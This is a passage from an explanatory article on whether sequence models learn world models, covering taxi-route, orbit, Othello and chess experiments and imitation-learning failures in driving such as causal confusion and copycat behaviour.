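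A low compression score can reflect rare errors in long continuations, rather than a failure to identify the intersection where two routes both end. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, and the model placed the taxi at the correct shared intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. A pair passes only if every move in 30 sampled continuations clears the 1 percent threshold after the other route. If each continuation has 85 moves, that is 2,550 predictions, and if each prediction had an independent 1 in 2,550 chance of falling below the threshold, 63 percent of pairs would fail. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved the destination from at most four moves away to more than 60, the score dropped from 98 to 17 percent.

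Beckmann and colleagues also followed a smaller model through its training on random walks.

| Training updates | Intersections with all legal moves correct | Intersections readable with at least 90% accuracy | Test rides with only legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 86.8% | 8.8% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 71.1% | 48.5% |
| 45,000 | 99.4% | 97.6% | 87.0% |
| 300,000 | 98.8% | 99.6% | 95.0% |

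The model learned which moves were legal long before it could reliably tell the intersections apart. Gwern's argument predicts this order, with the easier skill learned first. However, this result comes from only one training run, and the model was trained on billions of tokens about a single small map.

### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical force law

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions because he had found that they move in ellipses, but he couldn't explain why. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law that applies to much more than orbits. The force between a planet of mass m₁ and a sun of mass m₂ at distance r is

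F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did has also learned something like Newton's law.

A transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on the coordinates of planets and suns in 10 million simulated solar systems, predicted new orbits very accurately. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet would stay where it was. At 100 steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller.

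The researchers then used what they call an inductive-bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way when its data would allow many. They fine-tuned the model on a small invented task whose answers depend only on the true state of the world, checked how it extrapolated, and repeated this with many such tasks. A model that had learned to represent orbits by masses, relative positions and velocities should give similar answers for similar states. This one often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

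They also fine-tuned the model to predict forces. For the planets of our solar system, they gave it 1 percent of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on force strengths from thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise its predictions. This produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when they applied it to a simple program that had the true states.

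One objection is that the training task gave the model no reason to represent everything in Newton's formula. The simulated planets didn't pull on one another and were far lighter than their suns, so each followed a nearly fixed ellipse. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but that mass had almost no effect on its path. Two systems that differed only in a planet's mass would be in practically the same predictive state, so even an ideal predictor could ignore the difference.

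This can't explain the whole failure. For our solar system, Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which cancels out the masses. That leaves only the sun's direction and how the force changes with distance, and both follow from the positions in the model's input. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which can be inferred from the bodies' movements. The force law derived from its predictions was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong.

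The strange formulas themselves deserve less weight, because a search for a formula will return one for any set of inaccurate predictions, and this search could use sines and cosines as building blocks. The results show that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, but they don't show that the model contains five other laws.

Vafa and colleagues also gave a version of the task to three leading language models of 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, without labelling those ten values as forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The models had certainly encountered Newton's law in their training data, so the failure can't mean that they had never learned it. They may just not have connected it to the task. The experiment covered only five solar systems, but it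 shows why a failed inductive-bias probe is weak evidence about what a model has learned. The probe tests what a model defaults to when it learns a new task, and Vafa and colleagues didn't examine the orbit model's internals to see whether it represented anything closer to Newton's law.

There is also evidence that orbits contain enough information for a neural network to find the law of gravity. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lemos and others, who built Newton's laws of motion into a network's design, trained it on orbital data, and recovered his law of gravity from it. The plain transformer had the same kind of data but no built-in laws of motion, and it predicted orbits accurately without finding the law of gravity.

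### Boards grouped by their legal moves

For Othello, the inductive-bias probe gives each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tunes the model on 100 examples. It then measures two probabilities over many such tasks:

- P(same answer | same board), which should be high;
- 1 − P(same answer | different boards), which should also be high, because different boards have unrelated labels.

Vafa and colleagues rescaled both so that 0 is no better than an uninformative model and 1 is perfect. They did the same for a simpler world, in which a walker on a line of five positions moves left, moves right or stays put. The table compares transformers with and without earlier training on next-token prediction.

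| World and training | Same state, same answer | Different states, different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Line, no earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Line, next-token training | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Othello, no earlier training | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello, next-token training | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Learning to predict Othello moves made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart, probably because it grouped boards by their legal moves. Its score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when they had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they didn't. The researchers also fine-tuned Mamba, a sequence model that isn't a transformer, to output the whole board. Its boards often had some wrong discs but the same set of legal moves as the true board.

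This result doesn't necessarily conflict with Nanda and colleagues' finding that linear probes can recover nearly the whole board from Othello-GPT, because a model can represent every disc and still do badly on random labels. If two boards differ by only a few discs, a model that represents them disc by disc will tend to give them similar answers, which lowers its score. This is especially likely in the Othello test, because its full-length openings all contained the same ten moves in different orders.

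Vafa and colleagues also tried more natural tasks, and next-token training helped with all of them. A transformer with next-token training correctly identified which colour had more discs on the board 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for one without it. For identifying which half of the board held more black discs, the figures were 96.5 and 85.5 percent. The model had evidently learned a good deal about the board that was useful for tasks other than predicting moves.

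The taxi model helps explain how both findings could be true. It also grouped intersections by their legal moves, yet researchers could tell almost all the intersections apart. Grouping by legal moves is an efficient first step for a next-step predictor, and a model can keep the groups as it learns finer differences. Whether those differences affect a new task depends on how the model learns that task.

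### Training on more than the next step

Next-token training doesn't force a transformer to gather what it knows into a single summary of the present. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, added a second training task to encourage this. A small extra network takes the transformer's current final-layer activations and the next token, and tries to predict the transformer's next activations. The loss becomes

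next-token loss + a × (error in the predicted activations) + b × (error in the token probabilities they give),

where a and b set the weight of the extra terms.

If the predictions of both tokens and activations were exact, the current activations would contain everything the model needs to predict future tokens. They would give the probabilities for the next token. Together with that token, they would also give the next activations, which would give the probabilities for the token after that, and so on. The activations would therefore form a belief state, like those Shai and colleagues looked for.

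Teoh and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training and with multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several future tokens at once. All the models learned from the random walks through Manhattan. "Dimensions used" measures how compact the final activations are. The detours replaced three quarters of the model's choices with random legal moves.

| Training | Valid routes | Compression | Dimensions used | Valid routes with detours |
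|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 65% | 160 | 85% |
| Multi-token | 98.1% | 64% | 58 | 95% |
| Next-latent | 98.7% | 71% | 53 | 95% |

Even the ordinary model handled detours better than the original one, which scored 74 percent. Teoh and colleagues trained the ordinary model on the data six times instead of once because performance was still improving after the first pass. The models also differed in size, but some of the fragility that Vafa and colleagues reported in 2024 probably came from stopping training too early. Multi-token prediction did as well as next-latent prediction on detours, but not on compression.

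Beckmann and colleagues tested two of these models independently, using detours that always took the model's lowest-ranked legal move. Next-latent training made the streets much easier to recover from the model's internal states, with probes identifying the next intersection 94.8 percent of the time instead of 81.9. But driving again improved only slightly, with the model completing 78.5 percent of detour rides instead of 77.5. The benefit on ordinary text was also small. In language models with 1.3 billion parameters, next-latent training raised the average score on a set of standard tests from 58.8 to at most 59.2 and made next-token prediction slightly worse.

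Predicting further ahead can also teach a model false connections. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two routes, A→C→E and B→D→E. A small model trained to predict only the next place learned the connections in the data. Also training it to predict the place after next strengthened a connection from A to D, which neither route contained. Both C and D lead to E, so treating D as the next stop after A also helps to predict E.

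In larger artificial street networks, training on four tokens at once raised the average probability of such an illegal shortcut from 0.002 to 0.013 percent. Zhong and colleagues reduced it to 0.008 percent by also training the model's long-range predictions to match its activations on the true route. When they applied this method to shortest routes in Manhattan, compression rose from 11 to 14 percent and success with occasional detours rose from 69 to 73 percent, but the share of the model's distinctions that were real fell from 36 to 29 percent. These changes are small, and the model still mostly fails the tests.

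Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, got a much larger effect by changing the model's input. They built artificial worlds with 1,024 states, where actions obey a hidden rule, such as that "left" and "right" always undo each other. If moving left from state 2 leads to state 1, the rule implies that moving right from state 1 leads to state 2. They trained models on 95 percent of the transitions and tested them on the rest, all of which could be deduced from the rule and the training data.

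When the training sequences showed the state after every action, the models learned the transitions they had seen but did no better than chance on the others. In effect they had built a lookup table, which is easy here because a world with two actions has only 2,048 transitions. But using larger worlds and models didn't solve the problem for the "left" and "right" rule. Detkov and Thomson also trained models on the same paths with the intermediate states hidden from the input, so that the model had to combine two actions itself. With this change, accuracy on unseen transitions averaged 96 percent for three kinds of rule, but it stayed poor for rules under which repeating an action several times leads back to the start.

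This may help explain why the taxi model learned its map, since it too had to combine moves to track the taxi's location. The orbit model received the planets' positions at every step and could often predict the next position by extending the curve through recent ones. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the two tasks differ in many other ways.

Even with steps hidden, the models didn't always work out transitions that took more than one inference. With two-action paths, a transformer got 95 percent of the unseen transitions right when they followed directly from ones it had seen, but only 49 percent when it first had to infer another unseen transition. Four-action paths raised that 49 percent to 95 percent.

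Detkov and Thomson found a similar effect when they fine-tuned language models on family relationships among renamed people. Models trained on sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" almost never inferred the facts the researchers had left out. Models trained on sentences such as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" correctly named a missing grandparent 73 percent of the time. Some of that gain came from a shortcut, because the second kind of sentence nearly states the answer. The models did not learn from either kind to infer a person's children from sentences about their parents, which is harder because a parent can have several children.

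## Expert play compared with random play as training data

The taxi model with the accurate internal map was trained on random walks, and versions trained on sensible routes did much worse. This is a problem for the claim that predicting experts teaches a model about the world, because the random walks did not show expert driving.

### What experts leave out

Experts stay out of bad situations, so records of their play rarely show how to get out of one. In the situations they reach, they ignore most of the legal moves. Suppose a chess position has 30 legal moves and strong players choose equally among three of them. A model that predicts these players perfectly has a loss of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, whether or not it encodes that the other 27 moves are legal. Balogh and Jelasity point out that next-token training on high-quality games therefore doesn't let a model distinguish illegal moves from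 bad ones.

The same ignorance would increase the model's loss substantially if the player chose at random among all 30 moves. If the model treated one legal move as illegal and gave it a probability of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 30, its average loss in that position would rise by about 0.12 bits per move.

A model trained on expert games could still learn that terrible moves are legal if it learned general rules. A bishop move that is terrible in one position can be excellent in another, so master games contain nearly every kind of legal move somewhere. A model with a single rule for how bishops move would apply it in both positions. But a model that learns separate rules for particular cases, as Othello-GPT seems to, may need an example of each case.

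### Championship games of Othello

Li and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on games from human championships and another on random games. Vafa and colleagues later ran their compression and distinction tests on both versions, and a detour test that replaced some of the model's moves with random legal ones.

| | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| Training games | about 112,000 | 20 million |
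| Top predictions that are illegal | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Squares the best nonlinear probe gets wrong | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Compression | 0% | 98% |
| Distinction: share of true differences the model finds | 27% | 100% |
| Distinction: share of the model's differences that are real | 65% | 99% |
| Valid games with detours on 1% of moves | 66% | 99% |
| Valid games with detours on 10% of moves | 5% | 97% |

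The championship model's success rate on games with detours was well below 66 percent, because that figure includes games that had none. If each move has a 1 percent chance of being replaced, about 55 percent of 60-move games have no detour. Assuming the model got through all of those, it got through only about a quarter of the rest. Without detours, every game it played was valid, even though about 5 percent of its top predictions on held-out games were illegal, so it seems to have relied on familiar lines of play.

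The distinction test is unfair to a model trained on experts because it counts a move as allowed only if the model gives it a probability above 1 percent. A model that predicted champions' moves perfectly would give many legal moves less than that, so the test would score it as missing many true differences between boards. This doesn't explain the illegal predictions or the failures after detours.

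The difference in the amount of data is a bigger problem for the comparison, because the random-game model had about 178 times as many games to learn from. Karvonen suspected that the championship model did poorly because it had so little data, which is partly why he trained his chess models on 16 million human games. The larger chess model made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time, so a model can learn to play legally almost every time from enough human games. The Othello results can't separate the effect of the games' quality from the effect of their number, though championship games may still be poor training data for Othello.

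### Sensible routes through Manhattan

The taxi experiments offer a better comparison. Vafa and colleagues used a shortest-route program in place of expert drivers. They built a second dataset, called noisy shortest paths, by varying street lengths to imitate traffic, so the program took different routes between the same two points. Beckmann and colleagues compared a model trained on these routes with the random-walk model. Both models have 1.5 billion parameters.

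| | Noisy shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Rides in the training data | 31 million | 91 million |
| Tokens processed in training, including repeats | 8.4 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Intersections readable with at least 90% accuracy | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where editing the taxi's position usually works | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Intersections with all legal moves correct | 22.3% | 99.4% |
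| Average error in the internal goal compass | 23° | 18° |
| Adversarial detour rides that succeed | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The noisy-route model learned the direction of its destination, and 96 percent of its routes were valid when no detours were forced. Forcing it to take its lowest-ranked legal move 10 percent of the time reduced this to 4 percent. The random-walk model still completed every route in the same test.

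The 17.1 percent figure understates how much information the noisy-route model had about the taxi's position. Beckmann and colleagues read the position by comparing the model's activations with an average for each intersection. Vafa and colleagues used a trained linear probe on the same model, and it identified the current intersection 92 percent of the time. Their figure gives more weight to busy intersections, but it still shows that the model had a good deal of information about position. The edits are better evidence of how the model used that information. Changing the position usually had the right effect at only a sixth of the intersections, so this model apparently relied on the information much less than the random-walk model did, or stored it in a form that the edits couldn't change.

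The amounts of data still weren't equal. The noisy-route model processed more tokens, but it went through a smaller collection five times, whereas the random-walk model went through its larger collection once. Beckmann and colleagues' record of a smaller random-walk model during training suggests that this difference isn't the main explanation. After 10,000 updates, that model had processed about 0.66 billion tokens, less than half the size of the noisy-route collection, but it could already be read accurately at 71 percent of intersections and completed 29 percent of detour rides.

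A larger amount of expert-like data didn't help either. The noisy-route collection has about 14 times as many tokens as the collection of true shortest routes, and Vafa and colleagues also trained a larger model on it. But compression was 5 percent for the noisy-route model and 10 percent for the shortest-route model, and both failed every ride when detours replaced half of their moves. For this task, the evidence is strong that models learn more about the map from random behaviour than from expert behaviour.

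### Human and random games of chess

Chess seems to show the opposite. Balogh and Jelasity's adversary, designed to provoke illegal moves, succeeded 97 percent of the time against the model trained on 10 million random games, but only about 39 percent of the time against the model trained on 16 million Lichess games. Random games last longer, so the two collections contain similar numbers of moves (0.97 and 1.14 billion).

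Part of this gap comes from false endings, where the model wrongly predicts that the game is over. When only illegal moves are counted, the adversary succeeded in 44.5 percent of games against the random-game model, not much more than 39 percent. The true gap could be larger, because a game that stops at a false ending cannot produce an illegal move later.

The test also favours models trained on skilled play, because it checks only a model's most probable move. Suppose a model gives an illegal move a probability of 4 percent. If it spreads the rest evenly over 30 legal moves, each gets 3.2 percent and the model plays the illegal one. If it instead gives 50 percent to one strong legal move, it plays that move and the test misses the error. When the researchers chose each token from the models' four most probable, the adversary's success rate rose to 65 percent against the Lichess model and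 stayed at about 96 percent against the random-game model.

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the Lichess model was staying close to the games it had trained on. To test this, they began games with random legal moves by both sides, and then the adversary took over.

| Opening | Adversary succeeds against the Lichess model | Random opponent succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| From the training games | 39% | 11% |
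| 20 random moves | 66.7% | 24.4% |
| 40 random moves | 78.5% | 36.0% |
| 60 random moves | 86.4% | 49.5% |

Much of the model's apparent reliability therefore depended on familiar positions. But even after 60 random moves, the adversary succeeded less often against this model than against the random-game model, which started from openings in its own training data. That makes it hard to conclude that the random games would have been better training data, although this comparison again includes false endings and depends on the models' top choices.

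The two smallest collections provide the best control for size because each contains 500,000 games. One consists of random games and the other of high-quality games from a database called Millionbase.

| | Random games | High-quality games |
|---|---|---|
| Moves in the training data | 48 million | 37 million |
| Legal moves on new games of the same kind | 96.3% | 96.4% |
| Squares the probe gets right | 84.2% | 90.1% |
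| Strongest adversary succeeds | 100% | 100% |
| Random opponent succeeds | 95.4% | 82.3% |
| Random opponent provokes an illegal move | 60.9% | 72.4% |
| Model makes an error while playing both sides | 61.6% | 76.2% |

Neither set of games is clearly better for training. The two models made legal moves equally often, and the strongest adversary always beat both. The probe read the board more accurately from the model trained on good games, but that model's test games were shorter and probably less unusual. That model also made more illegal moves against a random opponent, as one would expect if good games provide little experience of bad positions. The model trained on random games lost more often overall, partly because it often predicted that the game had ended.

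The number of training games mattered far more than what kind they were. Training on 10 million random games instead of 500,000 raised the share of legal moves from 96.3 to 99.9 percent. The Lichess model also resisted attack better than a model trained on 8 million games in which Stockfish played White. One version of the adversary, which adds up the probabilities of all illegal moves, beat the Lichess model in 48 percent of games and the Stockfish model in 64 percent. The Lichess collection is nearly twice as large, but it may also have helped that its players blundered into positions Stockfish would avoid.

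Balogh and Jelasity trained some models on every legal option at each step, which gave them the information that well-played games leave out. This task differs from predicting an expert because whoever writes the targets has to know the rules.

### What random play leaves out

A model trained on random play can't learn what experts are trying to do. An Othello model, for example, would never learn from random games that corners are valuable, however long it trained.

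The taxi data include some information about goals, because each random walk is labelled with the place where it ended. Moves near the end of a walk therefore tend to lead toward the destination, which is enough for the model to learn which direction the destination is in. But its routes often pass the destination and loop back, as the random walks do, whereas 97 percent of the routes from the model trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible.

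Beckmann and colleagues found a direction in the random-walk model's activations that controls this behaviour. Pushing the activations one way along it makes the model drive almost straight to its destination, and pushing them the other way makes it wander more. So the model had learned much of what it needed for efficient driving, even though its training data didn't favour driving that way. This was possible because efficient driving takes little more than a map and a sense of direction, whereas a chess player who knows the rules and wants to win still has almost everything to learn about playing well.

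### Experts who experiment

Some experts try things they don't expect to work, because they want to find out what happens. A model trained on their behaviour might learn how to find things out for itself.

Suppose each box has three switches, one of which, chosen at random, turns on a lamp. The expert doesn't know which, so she tries each in turn and then goes back to the one that worked. A model that predicts only from how often each switch works has a loss of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits on her final choice, while a model that uses the results of her tests has a loss of zero. Next-step prediction therefore rewards the model for learning how she interprets an experiment. If she had already known the answer, she would have gone straight to the right switch, and the model could only have guessed which one.

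*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) trained agents to imitate an expert that first intervened on variables to find out which affected which, then used the results to reach a goal. The agents never acted for themselves during training, but at test time they experimented successfully and used causal links that had never appeared in the training data. They could also apply the strategy to new sets of variables.

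In a more complex environment, the agents needed explanations in words to generalise well. The explanations helped even when two features always occurred together in training, so that the demonstrations alone couldn't show which one mattered. Language models could also learn to experiment from a few worked examples in a prompt, if these included explanations.

These results are good evidence that learning by imitation doesn't limit a model to repeating correlations. But they depend on demonstrations that show the whole process of discovery, and the experiments used simplified environments. The paper also cautions that hidden common causes remain a problem for passive learners, and that learning by acting can be much more effective.

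Tournament players rarely try a bad move just to see what happens, since they would probably lose. Chess books contain many more bad moves of this kind, because annotators often give the tempting move that a master rejected and show how the opponent would punish it. A language model trained on such books can learn about situations that never arise in the masters' own games.

### Coverage of what?

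The noisy-route collection lacked examples of taxis that had gone the wrong way, which explains the taxi results better than missing streets do. After a few forced detours, the moves so far no longer look like part of any sensible route, so the model has little experience of working out where such a taxi is or how it should continue. Most streets must have appeared many times, even if traffic was very uneven, because the collection contains about 170,000 moves for each stretch of street in Manhattan.

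Random walks include these mistakes, and Manhattan is small enough for 91 million walks to cover it thoroughly. But the walks still have gaps, such as the long rides on which the random-walk model tended to get lost.

Chess has far too many possible positions to cover this way. Nearly every random game soon reaches a position that has never occurred before, so random games give a model broad experience of the rules. But very few reach the kinds of positions that arise when both sides play well, which are the ones people care about. Human games cover those positions better but give narrower experience of the rules, which may be why neither kind was clearly better training data when the collections were the same size.

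A better training set for taxis might combine random and expert driving by turning the taxi off course at random and then recording the shortest route from there to its destination. The data would include both the mistakes that experts avoid and how an expert would recover from them.

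## Imitators of drivers, robot operators and experimental subjects

The taxi models receive only a list of moves. A system that imitates a human driver usually receives camera images, which also show many things that accompany the driver's actions without causing them.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks predict the driver's actions accurately, but the first drives badly because it has learned to brake when the light is on, and the light doesn't come on until someone brakes. The second drives well.

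Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, the driver brakes in ten separate stretches of ten frames each, and the brake light turns on and off one frame after the driver presses and releases the brake. A model that brakes exactly when the light is on will miss the first frame of each stretch and brake for one extra frame after it. That makes 20 errors, so its predictions are 98 percent accurate, but if it drove the car it would never brake, because the light comes on only after the brake is pressed.

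This mistake is called causal confusion, in which an imitator treats something that merely accompanies the expert's action as its cause. Testing the model on more recordings of the same drivers doesn't expose it, because the light comes on when they brake in those recordings too. Unlike the clinician's records in the earlier example, which lacked the fact behind her decisions, the recordings show the pedestrian who made the driver brake.

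De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in five simple control tasks, including the video game Pong. In one version of each task, the imitator could also see the expert's previous action, which appeared as a small number in a corner of the Pong screen. All the imitators learned to predict the expert almost perfectly, but those that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never did. In Pong, seeing the previous action made the imitator play worse even though it predicted the expert better.

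They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two identical networks learned to drive from overhead images, and one of them also received the car's recent path.

| | With the recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

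The collision counts varied a lot, so that difference is less certain than the others. Still, the network with the better predictions drove worse.

De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a model must learn which inputs cause the expert's actions to predict what the expert would do after arbitrary changes to the input. Like Richens and Everitt's theorem, this result needs a much stronger premise than accuracy on the expert's own records.

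Their repair starts with a list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis G is a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every input variable that it treats as a cause. During training, the network receives a random G along with the inputs, and a zero in G blanks out the matching input. The finished network can therefore act on any hypothesis. With 30 variables there are about a billion of them, too many to try one by one, so the researchers assumed that each variable adds a fixed amount to a hypothesis's score:

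score(G) = w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + b.

They estimated the weights w from a limited number of trials. They either had the network act on a few hypotheses and measured the reward each one earned, or asked the expert what to do in the situations where the network's actions differed most across hypotheses.

Acting worked better than asking the expert, which helped in the two simplest tasks but not in the video games. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, acting let the method recover most of the lost performance within tens of attempts, while a rival method needed about 1,500. In Pong, the method treated the ball and the paddles as causes and ignored the number in the corner. It works best when each variable represents one separate thing, which pixels don't, and the researchers tested it only in simple simulations.

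Both methods use information that the recordings don't contain. Nothing in the recordings indicated that the network should ignore the number in the corner of the Pong screen, and it learned to do so only by playing the game or querying an expert.

### Repeating the last action

A driving model can often infer what the driver just did by comparing successive camera frames, even without a dashboard light that shows it. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named the resulting failure the copycat problem, in which the imitator predicts that the expert will repeat the previous action.

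Their example is a car waiting at a red light. The driver brakes at every step until the light turns green, then accelerates at every step. A model that always repeats the previous action mispredicts the driver only once, but if it controls the car, it will wait at the light forever.

Training can produce such a model because repeating the last action already gives a low loss. Suppose the recording has 100 steps and the driver's action changes once. A model that gives 99 percent probability to a repeat of the last action has an average loss of about 0.08 bits per step. Learning to read the traffic light can therefore save at most 0.08 bits per step, even though the car needs this to move. In Gwern's figures for text, too, the last gains in understanding reduce the loss very little.

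Wen and colleagues expected a model to copy earlier actions wherever the expert's actions change slowly and the model can recover the earlier ones from its input. To detect this copying, they trained a small network to predict each action of a simulated robot from the nine before it. The network predicted the imitators' actions more accurately than the expert's, with an error 8 times smaller in Hopper and 38 times smaller for a humanoid robot. More predictable imitators tended to perform worse. Some imitators of a running robot never started to move.

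Engineers had encountered this problem before under other names. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) lists six earlier studies in which imitators did worse with a history of observations than with a single image. It also cites a warning by Wen and colleagues that copying can harm an imitator's performance even when the history improves it overall.

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found that more training data could make a model drive worse. They trained networks in CARLA, a driving simulator, on recordings of a program that knew the position of every car and pedestrian. Their best model completed 97 percent of its routes in an empty town but only 42 percent in dense traffic. When they compared models trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, the models trained on 10 hours did best in most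 conditions.

In one typical failure, the car stopped and never started again, and this became more common as the amount of data grew. When the program's car stood still, it nearly always stayed still at the next step, so a low speed strongly predicted not accelerating. Extra hours of similar driving added many more such steps but few new reasons to start moving. Also training the network to estimate its speed from the image reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The amount of data probably wasn't the only influence on these results, because networks that differed only in their random starting values could also drive very differently.

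Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, tested directly whether a driving model was copying. They picked moments when the car was moving and the model had decided to keep going, then replaced all the earlier frames with copies of the current one, so that the car appeared to be standing still. In 41 percent of cases the model then stopped, although nothing on the road ahead required it to stop.

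To fix this, they had a separate part of the network predict only the change from the last action to the next, which makes knowing the last action much less useful. That reduced the unnecessary stops to 16 percent. The table shows how many of 100 drives each model completed in the town where it had trained.

| Model | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Sees one frame | 38 | 13 |
| Sees a history of frames | 67 | 34 |
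| Sees a history and predicts the change | 78 | 52 |

History helped a lot here, because a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving. So extra information doesn't always make an imitator worse. Even the model that often copied had learned something useful from the earlier frames.

### How small errors add up

An imitator's mistakes also change what it sees next. If it drifts toward the edge of the road, it gets camera images that a careful driver's recordings don't contain, which makes another mistake more likely.

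*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose an imitator makes a mistake with probability ε at each step as long as it stays in situations the expert would have reached. After its first mistake it is lost, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. If the task has T steps, then:

1. The probability that the first mistake happens at step t is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, which is never more than ε.
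2. The imitator then makes T − t + 1 mistakes, counting the first.
3. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or εT(T + 1)/2.

When one mistake leads to more, the total grows with the square of the length of the task. A model that makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 1,000 wrong would average 0.1 mistakes in ten seconds and 1 in a hundred seconds if its mistakes had no consequences. If it instead got every decision wrong after its first mistake, the averages would be 4.9 and 368. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a general version in 2010: over T decisions, the total loss of an imitator with error rate ε exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

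Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a model on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the model act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, train again and repeat.

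The extra cost is then at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the model itself gets into, and u is the most that a single mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately. A driver who has drifted a little can steer back within seconds, so u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If the car has gone over a cliff, even the expert can't recover, so u can grow with T as well. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that every method has quadratic growth in at least one task, even if it can question the expert.

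Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. An ordinary imitator kept falling off even when it was trained on more laps by a human expert, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, the model stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the ordinary imitator often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the imitator had no examples of what to do up close until DAgger supplied them.

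Corrective demonstrations can also expose a copycat, a model that just repeats its last action. Suppose a model is still braking 50 steps after the light has turned green. The expert would label all 50 steps "accelerate", so repeating the last action, which had been wrong once in 100 steps, is now wrong 50 times in a row. That gives the model a strong reason to use the light. But this only partly solved the problem when Chuang and colleagues tried it. After 150,000 queries to the expert, a model trained with DAgger completed 43 of 100 drives in dense traffic, compared with 34 for the ordinary model with a history and 52 for their own method.

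Long tasks don't always defeat plain imitation either. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) studies an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a learner that minimises the logarithmic loss used in next-step prediction. After n complete demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π| / δ) / n,

where D measures the distance between the courses of events that the learner and the expert would produce, and |Π| is the number of candidate strategies the learner chooses from. The length of the task doesn't appear. This doesn't contradict the quadratic bound, which starts from a fixed error rate per step, because longer demonstrations give the learner more steps to learn from and can reduce that rate. But the result applies only if the expert's strategy is among the candidates. A driving model that can't see what the expert saw has no such candidate.

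### Driving models with far more data

Most of these experiments used small networks in games or on simulated roads, and the largest driving dataset held 100 hours. One company has since trained a model on about 80 times as much driving, and another on more than 4,000 times as much.

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used up to 8,192 hours of driving data from NVIDIA's cars in more than ten countries. Their network predicts a path for the next three seconds from camera images. They left out earlier frames to make it rely on the current view of the road, but it still received the car's speed and acceleration, which reveal a lot about what the driver has just been doing.

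Its predictions kept improving with more data, but doubling the data from 4,096 hours to the full 8,192 reduced the error by less than 3 percent. The predicted position after three seconds was then off by 0.91 metres on average. The researchers estimated that reducing the error by another 5 percent would take 273,000 more hours. A larger network reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours.

In closed-loop tests, where the model's own actions determine what it sees next, the gains stopped much earlier. On two simulated highways with little traffic, the car drove farther before leaving the road as the training data increased to 256 hours, but the distance then levelled off at about one kilometre. Another 7,900 hours of data improved the model's predictions but not its driving. Making the planning part of the network larger didn't help, and neither did altering the training images to look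 more like the simulator's.

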